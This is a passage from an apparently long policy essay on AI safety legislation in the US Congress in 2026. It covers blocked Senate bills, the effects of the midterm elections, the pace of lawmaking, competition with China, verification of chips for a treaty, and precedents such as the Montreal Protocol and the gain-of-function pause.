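| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must take part in a federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day | No vote |
| Sanders's bill | A ban on artificial superintelligence | No vote |
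| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | A shutdown mechanism in every advanced model sold in the US | One senator blocked it on 16 September |
| Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act | An AI Safety Board, with access to models 45 days before release | One senator blocked it on 29 September |

The Cruz–Klobuchar draft had the most powerful sponsors. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating alongside John Thune, the majority leader. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), a company could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

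*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

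After the summer's break-ins, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models and would bar developers that refused to take part from releasing theirs. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill faced obstacles in both chambers. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. The House's Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed burdensome rules, and President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

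Bernie Sanders's proposed ban came closest to what Yudkowsky wants, but it would have covered only the United States, and no vote had been scheduled.

John Kennedy and Mark Warner each tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wondered whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that checks prescriptions, and offered a committee to study the subject instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected to Warner's bill.

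One objection was enough to block each bill, so these two defeats are little evidence of how many senators support them. Neither bill would have done much about the summer's incidents. Companies would have controlled Kennedy's switch, and they can't use it until they notice a problem. Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August. Warner's 45 days would have applied before release, but by then a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

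Congress had other unfinished business, including its budget, and the election was near. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". If he is right, the break-ins did not alarm Congress enough to make it act. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, which opponents of legislation could cite as an alternative.

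### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers and take control on 3 January 2027. A letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) says they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and many House Republicans.

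Some Republicans might join the Democrats. Hawley and Kennedy have written their own bills, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress and found the two parties close on AI safety but far apart on datacentres. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, though that works better for a short provision than for a new agency that can block models.

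The Democrats don't agree among themselves either. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. John Hickenlooper of Colorado thinks the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*), but Schumer announced the party's new leadership team on 3 December.

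In 2023, as Senate majority leader, Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI and gave technology executives a prominent place in them. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) say that the resulting report contained little about safeguards, and that bills on high-risk AI, election deepfakes and privacy all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed this on Republicans leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because the public never heard why the bills were needed.

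Any deal will probably involve the state laws. Republicans have repeatedly tried to override them, and some Democrats would accept this in exchange for federal rules. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. Congress has not passed an override, and the president can't easily impose one alone. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither he nor any agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

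The timing of an override matters as much as its length. If Congress overrode the state laws for three years from mid-2027, Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, might not start until 2030. Supporters of a federal bill would have to be confident that the bill's tests would begin sooner.

### Whether voters will force Congress to act

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think he leaves out how to get politicians to adopt a treaty. Politicians often ignore popular policies unless their jobs depend on them. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, yet in April 2026 it was still illegal under federal law. Asbestos was killing thousands of Americans a year, but the government did not ban its main remaining form until 2024. AI is harder to understand than either, and opponents of strict rules have money to spend on elections. These critics conclude that people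 who want strict rules should spend more of their time trying to replace politicians and less trying to persuade them.

Marijuana is also a counterexample, since about half the states have legalised it for recreational use. States have similarly passed AI laws while Congress was deadlocked. But states can't sign a treaty, so their laws help supporters of mandatory audits more than they help Yudkowsky, who wants one.

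AI rules are popular in the United States. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

It is much less clear that people vote based on AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and datacentres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that only 3% named AI datacentres when NBC asked in October for the single most important issue. Both results can be true, because people can care about many things. Politicians tend to worry most about the few voters who would change sides.

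Even 3% of voters could matter in a close race. If 300,000 people vote, 3% is 9,000. If a third of them switched parties, the margin would change by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Most members of Congress win by much more than that.

The bigger problem for AI safety is that these voters' main worry about datacentres, according to Reason, was the price of electricity. Voters backed restrictions on datacentres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, and 76% opposed a new one in their community. A senator can't learn from this whether to support tests for biological weapons. Electoral pressure may therefore produce the policy Leicht fears, a national limit on datacentres that moves them abroad.

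The election results are ambiguous. Newsweek classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning as AI "boosters", but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Democrats who featured datacentres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against datacentres.

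Replacing politicians is also harder than putting pressure on them. If a campaign has a 10% chance of persuading whoever wins the presidency and a 1% chance of electing its own candidate, it should try persuasion, and the threat of losing votes is one way to persuade. In November, that threat probably changed what candidates said about datacentres but not what Congress will do about dangerous models.

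### Laws and model generations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and announced Mythos Preview the following April. That is a new generation roughly every five or six months. Legislation is slower:

| Law | First proposed | Main duties begin | Time taken | Model generations at one per six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | 2 |
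| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Nearly 4 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months | Nearly 9 |

California looks quick partly because its legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared, while the rest of the law was under negotiation, so even a slow process can respond to some new developments.

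Governments don't have to rewrite a law for every new model. A duty to test whether models can help with biological weapons applies to this year's models and next year's. Details such as a threshold in arithmetic operations or a list of approved tests do go out of date. Slow lawmaking matters most when a danger appears that the law doesn't cover. Even California's pace could then be too slow, since Amodei's worry in September was about the next 6 to 12 months.

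### Delegated and emergency powers

Congress could let an agency update the details. The agency can move faster than Congress, but consulting the public and defending a rule in court often take more than a year. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. A court overturned the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that it chose the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and the agency took another eight years to ban the main form of asbestos still in use.

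In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An AI agency would therefore need explicit authority for any important action, including lowering a threshold or lengthening a waiting period. Congress would have to anticipate which powers the agency would need.

Presidents can act much faster than Congress. In October 2023, without a vote in Congress, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report very large training runs. Trump cancelled Biden's order about 15 months later, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market, and they were back twenty days later.

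So governments can respond quickly to warnings, but with powers that depend heavily on who is president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to limit those powers. A statute could authorise emergency orders for specified dangers, with the court approval that Anthropic suggested in June. An agency could then react in days instead of years. Congress, where this problem started, would have to pass the statute, but it would only have to do so once.

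### The lead over China

Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Critics of domestic rules often make a similar objection, that such rules slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. The world would then get the same dangerous technology from a government these critics trust less.

How quickly a rule would erode the American lead over China depends on how much it slows American developers. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months. Assuming a six-month lead, if American developers worked at 90% of their present speed and Chinese developers matched the old American pace, the lead would last five years. At 75% it would last two years, and at 50% one year. The lead would probably last longer than this, because Chinese developers learn from American models and so would slow down somewhat too.

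A test before release would reduce the lead by less than that. If a 45-day review held up every new model, customers would get each one 45 days later, a delay equal to about a quarter of the lead. But the delay wouldn't grow, and researchers could begin the next model during the review. The objection is therefore strong against a long American slowdown with no agreement abroad, but weak against audits and tests.

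It also assumes that China will do nothing. In the post where he called an AI takeover a hoax, Trump wrote that President Xi had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. Chinese law doesn't fit Trump's account. Since 2023, companies have had to assess many public chatbots and register them with the authorities before launch. An amendment to China's cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

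These Chinese rules mostly concern political content and public order. They don't limit how capable a model may be, so they aren't a form of pacing. But they show that a country can require a form of approval before release and stay within months of the frontier, which American opponents of testing rarely mention.

### Using trade to get an agreement

The United States could try to change China's incentives through trade. One proposal is to threaten tariffs and tighter chip controls if China refuses a deal on AI, and to offer to relax them if it accepts. Chips are the obvious thing to bargain with because Chinese developers want more of the best ones and depend on American designs and allied factories to get them.

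China can apply pressure too. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks Trump and Xi met, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs. The episode suggests that the two governments can strike a bargain quickly when both are suffering. It gives less reason to think such bargains last, because either side could resume the pressure a year later.

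Trade pressure also conflicts with Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead through export controls, because a government can't promise to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty and also keep them permanently. If it lifts them first, Chinese developers get the chips whether or not China keeps its word. The exchange would have to happen in steps, with more chips going to monitored datacentres as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, so the deal depends on inspectors being able to detect violations.

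### Checking chips and datacentres

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Methods for locating chips are fairly well understood. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and visit the datacentre that receives it. Large datacentres are hard to hide because their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

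The size of the forbidden training run makes a great difference. An H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The number of chips needed to finish a run in about a month is then:

| Training run | Chips needed | Approximate power use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit) | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts, like 1,000 homes |
| 10^26 operations (the threshold in the state laws) | 100,000 | 140 megawatts, like 100,000 homes |

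A government would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but 1,000 would fit in an ordinary industrial building and cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. MIRI's stricter limit is therefore much harder to police than a limit at the level of the American state laws. Newer chips are faster, so the numbers in both rows will fall.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how their owners use them. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a log of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short parts of the run to see whether they got the same records. A developer that had trained a different model, or a bigger one, could not produce a matching log.

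Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of a country's declared chips, and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of catching at least one that was used in the run is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the run uses 1% of the chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

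This only works for chips that the country has declared. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers had already taken some of the company's best chips to China. Nobody has a full record of the chips sold before any treaty. China is also building its own chip industry, and inspectors would need access to its chip factories too.

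Several technical problems also remain. Inspectors have to distinguish training from ordinary use, but in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Developers can split a training run among distant sites, and researchers have already trained smaller models that way. The equipment that records a chip's work has to resist tampering by a government that physically possesses it. It must also reveal enough to prove compliance without giving a rival the developer's methods or model. Engineers have ideas for solving each of these problems, but no two governments have tried them on each other's datacentres.

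Research into better methods is harder to monitor than large training runs, since it needs only people and a modest number of chips. A treaty that caps large training runs could start with current inspection methods and improve them over time, but the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would rely mainly on whistleblowers and spies.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have restricted a profitable technology worldwide before. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments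 tightened this requirement to a complete phase-out by 1996. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and most of the ozone layer should recover by about 2040.

The treaty could start weak because it let governments strengthen it later, which is how Amodei would like AI rules to work. It also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. A fund paid for by rich countries helped poorer ones switch away from CFCs. An AI treaty could copy both measures, with chips in place of CFCs.

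The ozone treaty had other advantages that would be hard to copy for AI. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could sell the replacements, whereas a developer that gives up superintelligence has no equally profitable substitute. The ozone layer also deteriorated slowly enough for governments to take 13 years to get from a prediction to a treaty, which would be 26 generations of AI models at two generations a year.

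Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because other countries can measure CFCs in the air and a training run leaves no such trace. Around 2012, emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again. Scientists noticed this in air samples, without needing access to any factory. They reported it in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

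### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has also tried pausing dangerous research on its own. Gain-of-function experiments can make a virus more infectious or deadly so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In October 2014, about three months after several accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, which required no new law.

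The pause stopped around 20 projects, but officials later let roughly half resume. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review for the riskiest proposals. By early 2023 only a handful of projects had gone through that review, and the government's advisers said its definition of risky research was too narrow. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause and gave officials 120 days to write a better policy, but they missed the deadline.

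Nobody can say whether the first pause prevented an accident. It gave scientists three years to settle which experiments were too dangerous, but they still disagreed when it ended, and much of the work resumed under a review that rarely applied. The pause also covered only research that the federal government funded, so private laboratories and other countries could continue.

A pause on AI would face the same disagreement about what counts as dangerous. It would also need stronger legal authority, because frontier developers get their money from investors and customers and wouldn't stop if the government withheld a grant.
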